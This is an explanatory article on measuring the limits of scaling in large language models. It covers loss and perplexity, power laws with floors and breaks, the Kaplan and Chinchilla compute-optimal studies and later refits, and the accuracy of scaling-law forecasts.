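# Measuring the limits of scaling in large language models

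## What would a limit to scaling look like?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text, and these models run chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Scaling means improving them by using a bigger network, more text to learn from and more computation. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) describes how most AI researchers before the 2020s expected progress to come from new network designs, and the idea that size alone could do so much was unfashionable. Scaling then brought large improvements. By the start of 2026, large AI and cloud companies had announced data-centre investments totalling hundreds of billions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

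People who argue about whether this improvement is about to end are often looking at different measurements and mean different things by "end". Understanding how training works and what makes up the loss, its basic measurement, clears up most of the confusion.

### Training and loss

Training begins with text that software has cut into tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. The network is a very long calculation with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that start out random. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the training loop. At each position in a stretch of text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts each parameter slightly so that the actual tokens become more probable. Loss is the number that summarises the comparison.

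The sentence "She poured the tea" can serve as an example, with each word as one token and made-up probabilities. After "She", a model gives "poured" a probability of 1%. After "She poured", it gives "the" 50%, and after "She poured the", it gives "tea" 25%. The loss on each of these three tokens is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, which gives 4.61, 0.69 and 1.39. The loss on the sentence is their average, 2.23 nats. A better model might give 2%, 50% and 50%, which lowers the loss to 1.77. Doubling a token's probability always lowers its loss by 0.69, so going from 1% to 2% on "poured" reduces the sentence's loss as much as going from 25% to 50% on "tea".

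The loss is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here 9.3 for the first model and 5.8 for the second. Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on building language models, gives some reference points: a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1, a model that gives every correct token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, and a model that gives every token in its vocabulary the same probability has a perplexity equal to the size of that vocabulary. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits and equals the average number of bits per token that a program needs to store the text using the model. This is why *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) can describe training a predictor and training a compressor as the same thing.

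Researchers measure loss on held-out text, which the model did not see in training, because a model can lower its loss on familiar text by memorising it. They also have to keep the tokens the same. Suppose a different tokenizer, the software that cuts up the text, splits "poured" into "pour" and "ed", and the model gives "pour" a probability of 1% and then "ed" nearly 100%. The total loss has not changed, but it is now divided by four tokens instead of three, so the average drops from 2.23 to 1.67. That is lower than the better model's loss, even though the model's predictions have not improved. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) names this as one of the two obvious weaknesses of using loss to compare companies' models, since tokenizers and data sets differ between model families. Dividing by bytes or characters of text, which everyone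 counts the same way, removes part of the problem.

Three quantities describe the size of a training run. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens the model processes, and C is the training compute, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). For a standard model, C is roughly 6 × N × D, so training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) counts a text in D each time the model processes it, and counts only active parameters in N, because some networks use only some of their parameters on each token.

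All of this is pretraining, which produces a base model that continues text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training is everything that comes after: practice on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, argues that, roughly, pretraining supplies the knowledge, post-training gives the model access to it, and the harness, the software that connects a model to tools and files, lets the model apply it. A base model's loss measures only what pretraining contributes.

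### Shrinking returns, floors and breaks

"Hitting a wall" can mean at least three different things, which the table below distinguishes using invented losses. Each row has ten times the compute of the row above.

| Training compute (arbitrary units) | Steady power law | Floor close by | Break after 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.60 | 2.30 | 2.60 |
| 100 | 2.28 | 2.09 | 2.28 |
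| 1,000 | 2.02 | 2.03 | 2.22 |
| 10,000 | 1.82 | 2.01 | 2.16 |

The loss in the steady column also has a floor, at 1.00, but stays well above it. The excess loss, meaning the amount above the floor, starts at 2.00 and shrinks by a fifth with every tenfold increase in compute. This pattern is a power law, in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor always changes the output by the same percentage. A scaling law is a fitted formula that usually has this shape. The gains in the column are 0.40, 0.32, 0.26 and 0.20 nats. They keep shrinking but never reach zero, and each takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

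On a chart with linear axes, this looks like a limit. If the horizontal axis is ten centimetres long and runs to 10,000 units, 61% of the whole improvement happens in the first millimetre, which covers the first 100 units, and 17% happens in the last nine centimetres. The curve drops steeply and then looks almost flat. On a logarithmic horizontal axis, every factor of ten takes up the same width. If the vertical axis also shows the logarithm of the excess loss, the same five numbers lie on a straight line, with no sign of slowing.

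Both pictures are correct, but the straight one can mislead. The line is straight only after the floor is subtracted. The raw losses in the steady column fall by 13%, then 12%, 11% and 10%, so their line bends although the law behind them has not changed. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) criticizes the habit of drawing straight lines through raw loss for this reason, and adds that subtracting the floor requires a very accurate estimate of it, which researchers often lack. Forethought notes that plotting software stretches the axes until the line runs from corner to corner, so readers have to judge steepness from the numbers, not from the slope on the page. If only the horizontal axis is logarithmic, as is usual in charts of test scores, a straight line means that each equal increase in score requires multiplying compute by the same factor, so the compute required grows faster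 than it would under a power law.

Whether shrinking returns count as a limit depends on prices and on what people do with the models, so the scaling curve alone can't settle it. In the steady column, halving the excess loss takes about 1,300 times the compute. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026) calculates a factor of 1,024 for an exponent of 0.1, and concludes that such a regime has no wall in form but is unsustainable in practice. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, puts more weight on predictability and on efficiency, which affects the burden along with the exponent. Better hardware and software let a developer make the same progress along the curve at lower cost. Forethought grants that the scaling is poor but asks what the result is worth, since a small technical gain could bring a large financial one.

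Loss has a floor because text is partly unpredictable for any model. After the words "My sister was born in the month of", a reader who knows nothing about the sister can do no better than give the twelve months roughly equal probability, for a loss of about 2.48 nats. The irreducible loss, E, is the average of all such unavoidable losses. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) identifies E with the loss of an ideal predictor, which more parameters and more data do not change.

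An apparent floor may apply to only one set-up. If developers train a small network on more and more text, its loss flattens because the network has no capacity left, but a larger network's loss would keep falling. Hestness and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, concede that it may be hard to tell irreducible error from a shortcoming of the models. They suggest comparing the models with people who have the same information. If people do better, the true floor is lower than the models' results suggest. Their sketch of a typical learning curve also has a flat stretch at the beginning, where the model has seen too little data to do more than guess, so a flat curve can also come before an improvement.

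The last column shows a break. It matches the steady column exactly up to 100 units, after which each tenfold increase removes a twentieth of the excess instead of a fifth. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) gives a general form for such curves, a chain of power laws whose slope changes smoothly or sharply at each joint. The slope can also become steeper. In a one-line note, *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, Gwern Branwen argues that the phrase should be reserved for results worse than the known law predicts, since returns always diminish under a power law. By that standard, a disappointing model proves little until its result is compared with what the trend predicted. A break may also come from faulty training settings, which Hestness and colleagues advise developers to check first when their results depart from the trend.

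Between the bottom two rows of the table, the gains in the last two columns are 0.02 and 0.06 nats. The model with the smaller gain has almost nothing left to learn from its text, but the other is still more than a nat above its floor. Someone who saw only those two rows might well call both a plateau, a state in which more input brings no measurable gain.

### Limits of supply and limits of principle

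A developer may be unable to reach the next row of the table even while the scaling law still holds, because it may run out of the text, chips, electric power or money needed for training. Forethought describes the financial side as a chain in which each model has to earn enough to pay for the next, until power, chip production or data limits further scaling.

Practical limits of this kind slow the fall in loss over time without changing the curve of loss against compute. A developer who multiplies compute by ten every year moves down one row a year. If the supply of chips allows compute only to double each year, moving down one row takes more than three years, and the slowdown appears when loss is plotted against date but not when it is plotted against compute. A shortage of fresh text may also change the curve of loss against compute, because developers have to reuse old text. Researchers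 who study these limits mostly estimate the stocks and growth rates of the inputs rather than study models.

A theoretical limit would apply whatever the budget. One such limit is the unpredictability of text. Another is what a network's architecture, or design, can compute at all. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which perform a fixed number of successive steps for each token they produce, and some problems need more steps than that. Training cannot increase this number, although a model can partly get round the restriction by writing out intermediate results and reading them back. The studies here are mathematical proofs, and a correct proof can still concern a point that no developer will ever come near. The minimum loss, E, also does not set a limit on usefulness. A model that reached it would still be unable to guess the sister's birth month, but would otherwise predict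 human writing as well as anything could.

### Where a plateau could appear

Loss is the first place to look for a limit to scaling, whether in studies that fit scaling laws or in a series of base-model losses that a company publishes. It is also the measurement furthest from anything a user notices. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), discusses the common objection that models with the same base-model loss can grow more capable over the years, because developers get better at everything outside pretraining. They can improve post-training or use more inference compute, which is computation done when the model answers, for instance on longer reasoning or repeated attempts. None of this changes the base model's loss.

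The second place a limit could appear is in test scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a marking scheme, so its scores cannot exceed 100%, and the ceiling is slightly lower if the answer key contains mistakes. When the best models all score near that ceiling, the benchmark is saturated and no longer separates them, even if their loss is still falling. A score can also stay flat for a while because the loss is an average over many kinds of text, and the improvement may be in kinds the test doesn't cover. Studies that predict task performance try to relate loss to test scores, and analyses of saturated benchmarks examine whether the models stopped improving or the test stopped measuring their improvement.

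The length of task a model can complete can keep growing even as its accuracy on single steps levels off. Suppose a task consists of steps, each of which the model gets right with the same probability, and a single mistake spoils the whole task. At 90% per step, the model has an even chance of finishing a task of about 7 steps. At 99% this rises to 69 steps, and at 99.9% to 693. Scores on a test of single steps would flatten out, going from 90 to 99 to 99.9, while the length of the task grew about tenfold each time. Real tasks are easier than this in that a model can notice a mistake and repair it, but sometimes harder because mistakes tend to cluster. Studies of trends across successive models track the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. They also track indices that combine many benchmarks into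 one score.

Usefulness at work is the hardest of these to measure. Studies of it compare what people or firms produce with and without the models. Usefulness can rise suddenly even when technical progress is slow, if a small gain in reliability means that nobody has to check the output any more. It can also stay flat while the other measures improve. For example, a programmer whose assistant writes twice as much code may not finish much sooner if they still have to read every line before release.

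## How is a scaling law measured?

A developer can usually afford to train its largest model only once, so it trains many small models first and uses them to predict how the large one will perform. It chooses a network design, a collection of text, a tokenizer and the settings of the training program. Then it trains networks of different sizes on different amounts of text, records the loss of each, and fits a formula to the results. The developer uses this formula to estimate the loss at sizes that nobody has trained yet.

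The formula also helps developers decide how to divide compute between parameters and tokens. Since C is roughly 6 × N × D, a developer with a fixed budget who doubles the parameters has to halve the tokens. A network that is too small runs out of capacity, and one that is too large is trained on too little text to use its capacity. The split with the lowest loss, which researchers call compute-optimal, lies in between. The two best-known studies of scaling reached very different estimates of this split, and other researchers took several years to find out why.

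### The 2020 power laws

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens from web pages linked on Reddit. Their parameter counts left out the embedding table, which turns each token into the numbers the network works with, because the results followed a single trend more closely without it.

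They measured each input separately while keeping the others plentiful. For size, they trained networks on the whole collection until further training hardly lowered the loss. For data, they trained one network design on fractions of the collection and stopped each run when the loss on held-out text no longer fell. For compute, they laid all the training curves over one another and picked out the model with the lowest loss at each amount of compute. All three sets of results fell close to straight lines on logarithmic axes:

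L ∝ N^−0.076  L ∝ D^−0.095  L ∝ C^−0.050

Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 0.95, and ten times the compute lowers it by 11%, provided the model is the best size for its compute budget. That best size grew as C^0.73, which leaves C^0.27 for the tokens, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times as large but train it on only 1.9 times as many tokens. Developers largely followed this advice. Over the next two years, the largest models grew from 175 billion to 530 billion parameters, while most still trained on about 300 billion tokens.

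### Three ways to find the best split

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate how best to divide a given amount of compute between model size and training tokens.

In one method, researchers trained each of a fixed set of model sizes four times on different amounts of data, with the longest run 16 times the length of the shortest. They smoothed the training curves, found the size with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 amounts of compute, and fitted a power law to those sizes. The best size grew as C^0.50, where C is the amount of compute.

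*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* used equal-compute (IsoFLOP) curves. The researchers set nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and, within each, trained models of many sizes on as many tokens as the budget allowed. At each budget, final loss fell and then rose as model size increased, so they fitted a parabola to the losses and took its lowest point as the best size. They then fitted a power law to these nine sizes and found that the best size grows as compute to the power 0.49.

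The remaining method fits one formula to the final losses of all the runs together:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. The size term, A/N^α, is the loss from having only N parameters, and the data term, B/D^β, is the loss from training on only D tokens. A program searches for the five constants that bring the formula closest to the recorded losses. It starts from many different guesses because a search can get stuck on constants that fit better than nearby values but aren't the best overall. Calculus then gives the best split between parameters and tokens. At the optimum, adding 1% to the parameters and taking 1% from the tokens leaves the loss unchanged, so αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Combined with C = 6ND, this means the best size grows as C^(β/(α+β)), and the fitted constants gave an exponent of 0.46.

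All three results are close to one half, so Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion. But small differences in the exponent produce larger differences in the predictions as models grow. For a model with 67 billion parameters, the training-curve method gives 1.5 trillion tokens and the parametric formula gives 4.1 trillion. At 10 trillion parameters, the two estimates are 216 trillion and about 1,400 trillion tokens.

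DeepMind tested the conclusion by training a large model, Chinchilla, with about the same compute as its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher, and had a lower loss on every part of a large text collection. The comparison is imperfect because Chinchilla also used a better optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and its larger training set was more likely to include the test passages. The result is still strong evidence that Gopher was too large for its compute budget, but it is much weaker evidence for any particular exponent, since it compares only two large runs.

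Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. Many developers deliberately train on far more tokens per parameter, because a smaller model costs less to run.

Equal-compute curves are perhaps the most popular of the three methods, and their users include Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the method gives slightly wrong answers even on noiseless artificial data. It fits a symmetric parabola to a valley that is lopsided unless α equals β, so the parabola's lowest point is not at the best size. With the Chinchilla exponents, the error is 0.3% if the trained sizes run from half to twice the best size, and 4.1% if they run from a sixteenth to 16 times the best size.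 The error is the same percentage at every compute budget, so the estimated exponent is correct even though the sizes are not.

Real experiments add larger errors, for example when the trained sizes are not centred on the valley. On the published data for Meta's Llama 3, Czech and colleagues found that the parabolas gave a token count about 60% higher than a direct fit of the formula did. They recommend the direct fit, which is easier than its reputation suggests because an ordinary linear fit gives E, A and B for any trial values of α and β, so the program has to search over only those two numbers.

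### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues published the constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, N^0.34 is about 4,870 and D^0.28 is about 2,520. The size term is therefore 406.4 / 4,870 = 0.083 nats and the data term is 410.7 / 2,520 = 0.163 nats. The total loss is 1.937 nats, of which 0.247 is excess loss. The table compares this result with three ways to use ten times the compute.

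| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Excess loss | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.247 | 1.937 |
| Ten times the compute, all on size | 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.038 | 0.163 | 0.201 | 1.891 |
| Ten times the compute, shared equally | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 0.175 | 1.865 |
| Ten times the compute, all on data | 70 billion | 14 trillion | 0.083 | 0.086 | 0.169 | 1.859 |

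If a tenfold increase in compute is split equally between model size and training data, 71% of the excess loss remains. The total loss falls by less than 4%, because most of it is the floor, which scaling can't reduce. If developers always used the formula's best split, halving the excess loss would take about 90 times the compute.

The row that puts everything into data does slightly better than the equal share because the parametric formula gives smaller models than the other two methods do. For Chinchilla's budget, the formula's best split is 32 billion parameters, less than half of Chinchilla's size, and 3 trillion tokens. The predicted loss there is 1.930, only 0.007 nats lower than Chinchilla's. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that two runs with the same settings and different random starting points differ by about 0.02 nats, so nobody could tell these two models apart by their loss.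 Loss changes so little near the best split that the split is hard to locate, and missing it does little harm. For Llama 3, the 60% error in the token count would have wasted 6.5% of the training compute, or about $1.4 million.

The constants are rounded, and the rounding affects the results. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) lists them with more decimals, including α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849. With those values, Chinchilla's calculated loss is 1.920 instead of 1.937, a difference equal to a quarter of the reduction from the tenfold increase in compute. The best model size for its budget becomes 41 billion parameters instead of 32 billion.

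A business decision can also look like a slowdown. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens uses 22% more compute than Chinchilla, but the formula gives it a worse loss of 1.948. On a chart of loss against training compute, the model would look like a step backwards, although its developer accepted the higher loss to get a model that is cheap to run.

### Why the two studies disagreed

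With a thousand times the compute, an exponent of 0.73 gives a network 155 times as large and 6.5 times as much text, while an exponent of 0.50 multiplies both by 32. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference in exponents to the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far the training program moves the parameters at each step. It usually rises during a short warmup and then decays towards zero by the end of the run, and the decay lowers the final loss. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for all their runs, so the losses they measured early in a run were higher than a shorter run with its own full decay would have given. *Agentic Large Language Models* still gives a version of this explanation.

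It turned out to be mostly wrong. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the 2020 set-up and then changed one thing at a time. They did over 900 training runs, with models of 5 to 901 million parameters, on two collections of web text, OpenWebText2 and RefinedWeb. The table shows the exponent for the best model size after each change.

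| Set-up | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 set-up | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Last layer included in the compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorter warmup for smaller models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Settings tuned for each size, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The largest change comes from how the network's last layer is counted. This layer turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The 2020 count omitted it, which made little difference for the larger models but left out about 90% of the computation in the smallest. As a rough illustration, suppose the best model size really grows tenfold when compute grows a hundredfold, an exponent of 0.5. If the count misses 80% of both size and compute for the small model and 10% of both for the large one, size seems to grow 45-fold and compute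 450-fold, and the measured exponent rises to 0.62.

The warmup in the 2020 runs lasted 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens, at every model size. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 5 million parameters needs only 100 million tokens. Small models therefore had to train far longer than they should have to get past the warmup, and once larger models no longer had this problem, the best number of tokens barely grew. Matching the decay to each run, which Hoffmann and colleagues had thought essential, moved the exponent by only 0.03. The remaining difference came from settings that suited large models better than small ones. For example, each step used half a million tokens, so small models finished after a few hundred steps. When Porian and colleagues tuned these settings for each model size, they got an exponent close to 0.50 with no decay at all.

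Pearce and Song explained most of the difference between the 2020 and Chinchilla exponents with algebra. They assumed the formula fitted to the Chinchilla data was correct, used it to generate artificial training curves for models in the 2020 size range, and left the embedding table out of the parameter count. Fitting a line to these curves gave an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used. They found a similar effect in a small experiment with five models of at most 4.6 million parameters, where the exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

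The two explanations give different weight to each cause, partly because they start from different figures. Kaplan and colleagues first measured 0.88, then got 0.73 after correcting for the number of tokens in each step. Pearce and Song explain the corrected figure, which counting alone can account for, while Porian and colleagues explain the original one. For their larger experiment, Porian and colleagues tuned their settings on runs of 20 tokens per parameter, which could have favoured the answer they found, although their own check suggests that the effect is small.

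So 0.73 was a fair measurement of one training recipe and one way of counting. A scaling law always describes the training procedure as well as the text. Porian and colleagues found that a shorter warmup and better tuning each lowered the loss of their smallest runs by up to 0.5 nats but hardly helped the largest. If a developer fits a curve to small models trained with poor settings, the curve is too steep, and a well-trained large model falls short of it, which would look like a slowdown. By contrast, leaving out learning-rate decay hurts larger models more, because decay helps more as compute grows.

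Only the fully tuned runs followed a power law with a floor that also predicted larger runs well, and Porian and colleagues suggest treating a predictable trend as a sign of good settings. The training text also affects the result. Using equal-compute curves, Hoffmann and colleagues got an exponent of 0.50 on web pages and 0.53 on computer code. In *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of the field, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) report that the choice of equation and the fitting procedure can also change a study's conclusions.

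The exponent of 0.73 also led to an estimate of where scaling would end. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their laws contradicted each other when extrapolated far beyond their data. Under the compute law, loss should fall as C^−0.050, but the data law allowed it to fall no faster than about C^−0.03 if tokens grew only as about C^0.26. The two curves cross at roughly 9 × 10²³ FLOP, which corresponds to a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats. They conjectured that transformers might reach their best possible performance there, give or take a factor of ten. Most of the contradiction came from the slow growth of data. If tokens grow as C^0.50, the data law allows C^−0.048, almost the same as the compute law, and the curves cross only at vastly greater compute.

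### What the formula assumes about a plateau

The 2020 scaling laws have no minimum loss, so they predict that the loss would reach zero with enough compute. Kaplan and colleagues knew this was impossible, but they saw no sign of the loss levelling off and didn't need a minimum to fit their data.

Because the formula includes E, the loss it predicts must eventually plateau. It plateaus sooner if only one input grows. A model with 70 billion parameters and unlimited text would stop at 1.77 nats, and a model of unlimited size trained on 1.4 trillion tokens would stop at 1.85. When both inputs grow together, the plateau is much further away. If the formula held that far, developers could increase Chinchilla's compute 10,000-fold before a further tenfold increase lowered the loss by less than 0.02 nats, the difference between two runs with the same settings.

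How far off it is depends heavily on E, the loss floor, which nobody has observed. At the largest budget among the equal-compute curves, the formula's best loss is 2.23 nats, more than half a nat above the floor of 1.69, so E has to be estimated from how the curve bends at losses well above it. Pearce and Song also list the constants from *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), which refit the same data and found an E of 1.82.

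The formula cannot represent a break. All its terms fall smoothly at fixed rates, so a sudden bend in the real curve distorts the fitted constants. In the earlier table, the invented losses with a break after 100 units are 3.00, 2.60, 2.28, 2.22 and 2.16, and their true floor is 1.00. The best-fitting power law with a floor puts the floor at about 2.08 and misses no point by more than about 0.05 nats, an error that noisy runs could easily hide. A researcher would report that the model had almost nothing left to learn, when progress had slowed far above the true floor.

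The Chinchilla data do contain a gentler bend. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted separate lines to the first, middle and last third of the points with the lowest loss for their compute, and the slopes differed. A forecast from very small models would therefore not match one from larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues left the bend out of their law, so the best model size for large compute budgets may be even smaller than their exponents imply.

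## How far beyond its data can a scaling law be trusted?

DeepMind published the losses behind the Chinchilla formula as coloured dots on a chart. For *Chinchilla Scaling*, Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues at the research group Epoch AI extracted data for 245 of the more than 400 runs from the image file. Each dot's position gives the model's size and compute, and its colour gives the loss to within about 0.01 nats. The team fitted the same formula to 240 of the runs, leaving out five with unusually high losses.

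The published constants fitted these runs poorly, partly because the data exponent had been rounded, which raises the data term by about 13% for a typical run. The fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best constants. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the error over the runs instead of summing it, which made the values so small that they met the program's stopping condition too early. A complete search gives E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366.

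The early stop also produced an implausibly narrow confidence interval. Hoffmann and colleagues reported that the exponent for the best model size lay between 0.454 and 0.455. An interval that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs. The refit gives an exponent of 0.51, with a standard error of about 0.02. This agrees with DeepMind's other two methods and implies about 20 tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, whereas the original constants imply about 70. For runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, the refit is still compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

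### How much improvement is left

The table compares the losses that the two sets of constants give, using the unrounded values for the original fit.

| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, original fit | Loss, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.531 | 2.530 |
| 5 billion | 100 billion | 3 × 10²¹ | 2.204 | 2.219 |
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.921 | 1.974 |
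| 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁶ | 1.773 | 1.863 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.693 | 1.817 |

The top two rows lie within the range of DeepMind's experiments, where the fits differ by less than the 0.02 nats or so that separate two runs with the same settings. The gap grows to 0.05 nats at Chinchilla's size and 0.09 with a thousand times Chinchilla's compute. By then the original fit's forecast is below 1.817, the refit's floor, which no amount of compute could reach if the refit is right. The original constants imply that a developer could reach that loss with about 54 times Chinchilla's compute.

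The refit is better than the original fit because its search finished, but it doesn't settle where the floor, E, is. Its standard error for E is 0.03, yet E rose from 1.82 to 1.89, more than two standard errors, when Besiroglu's team put the five omitted runs back. That is more than half as far as E moved when the original mistake was corrected, even though the five runs had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, far fewer than anyone uses to train a large model. The standard error doesn't account for this shift because it measures only chance variation among the runs, assuming that the formula is right and the choice of runs is sound. The floor is also hard to locate outside text. *Predict before you train* (2026) fits the same formula to models of particle collisions and gets values for both exponents, but can only place the floor below about 0.2.

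### Equally good fits with different forecasts

Even after an unfinished search for the best constants is corrected, different constants can fit the same runs about equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula in the standard way to four published ladders, which are series of runs of increasing size. They then looked for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well, and extended the fits to 300 times the largest compute in each ladder, at 20 tokens per parameter. The most optimistic and most pessimistic fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss.

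Some of that spread comes from imperfect searching, since the standard fits had errors between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible. To find the lowest possible error, Mlodozeniec and Frei wrote a program that divides the range of possible constants into boxes and calculates the smallest error that any fit in a box could have. It discards boxes that cannot contain a good fit and splits the others further. On an artificial ladder, two fits within 1% of the lowest possible error still differed 75-fold in the compute they required. Applying the same guarantee to forecasts from the four real ladders would have taken more computation than Mlodozeniec and Frei had available, so nobody knows how much of the 14 to 146 would remain after a perfect search.

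These factors seem worse than the matching errors in loss because the curve is so flat. At a thousand times Chinchilla's compute, lowering the loss by 0.01 nats takes another 2.4-fold increase in compute under the original constants, and a 1% error in the forecast loss corresponds to a factor of five in compute. A forecast can therefore predict the next model's loss very accurately and still be nearly useless for estimating how much compute is needed to reach a given loss.

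The advice on dividing compute between model size and training text seems more reliable. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis in several ways and found that the advice still held. But the fit needs to include large enough models. Using the 245 reconstructed runs, *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) got an exponent for the split of 0.67 from the 221 models with up to 4 billion parameters. Leaving out the runs with the highest losses lowered it to 0.56, and the full sample gave 0.48.

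### Which runs, and which formula

Many developers train every model in a ladder at the same ratio, such as 20 tokens per parameter. The size term and the data term then shrink together, so the losses contain almost no information about how much each term contributes. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) prove that this problem grows as the two terms' exponents, α and β, get closer to each other.

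In an invented, extreme case, both exponents are 0.34. The constants A = 400 and B = 400 then give the same loss as A = 250 and B = 815 for every model trained at 20 tokens per parameter, so no number of such runs could show which pair is right. For a model with one billion parameters trained at 200 tokens per parameter, the excess loss is 0.406 nats with the first pair and 0.335 with the second. Developers who train small models on far more text than is compute-optimal need this kind of forecast.

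Kricheli and colleagues also trained about 1,900 models with 5 to 77 million parameters. In 97.3% of comparisons, fits to runs that varied model size and amount of text more freely predicted held-out models better than fits to runs at 12 fixed ratios of the two. They then checked 24 published designs and found that 11 had a wide enough spread of ratios. DeepMind's easily did, with ratios from 0.04 to 341. Most of the other 13 fell short by less than a factor of four. Kricheli and colleagues take this to mean that the split between the size and text terms is poorly determined, not that the fit is worthless. Their models were tiny, so the benefit for large ones is still unclear.

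Readers often can't check choices like these. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers, of which 28 describe how the curve was fitted and 19 provide their analysis code. Of the papers that report how many data points they used, most used fewer than 50, and only 13 of the 51 involved training a model with more than 2 billion parameters. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how far beyond its data a scaling law stays accurate. They also list the learning-rate schedule among the choices that change results.

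The choice of formula matters most when the training runs cover few combinations of model size and token count. *Skaling* (2026) adds one constant to Chinchilla's formula, an exponent on the sum of the size and data terms. When both formulas were fitted to a full grid of sizes and token counts, the error of Chinchilla's formula on the most distant held-out runs was only 6% larger than that of the extended formula. When they were fitted to just an L-shaped part of the grid, it was six times as large as the extended formula's.

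The most valuable addition to a plain power law for language-model loss is a floor. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* compares several formulas' forecasts on five series of losses, each measured as training data increased. A power law without a floor missed the held-out points by 0.6% to 1.7%, and including a floor cut that error by a factor of 10 to 22. Adding breaks lowered the error further in four of the five series, by at most 42%, and raised it in the other. So a floor improves forecasts over a moderate distance even when its exact value is uncertain.

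### Forecasts that came true

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a much longer extrapolation. The company predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained by the same methods with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It fitted a power law in compute plus a constant for irreducible loss, and measured loss on internal code it had kept out of the training data. It made the forecast shortly after the run began, without using partial results. OpenAI calls the accuracy high, but it gives no figure for the error and does not disclose the model's size or compute.

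Marin, an open project for training language models, ran a more recent test that outsiders can examine. It trained a series of increasingly large models called Delphi, and Will Held reported the results in May 2026 in *Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit*. The smaller runs used between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The largest used 10²³ FLOP to train a model with 25 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, Marin Community's description of one of the models, reports that a forecast registered in advance came within 0.2% of the largest run's final loss. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reports another such forecast, of 2.252 nats for a network with 129 billion parameters. The finished model's loss was lower than forecast.

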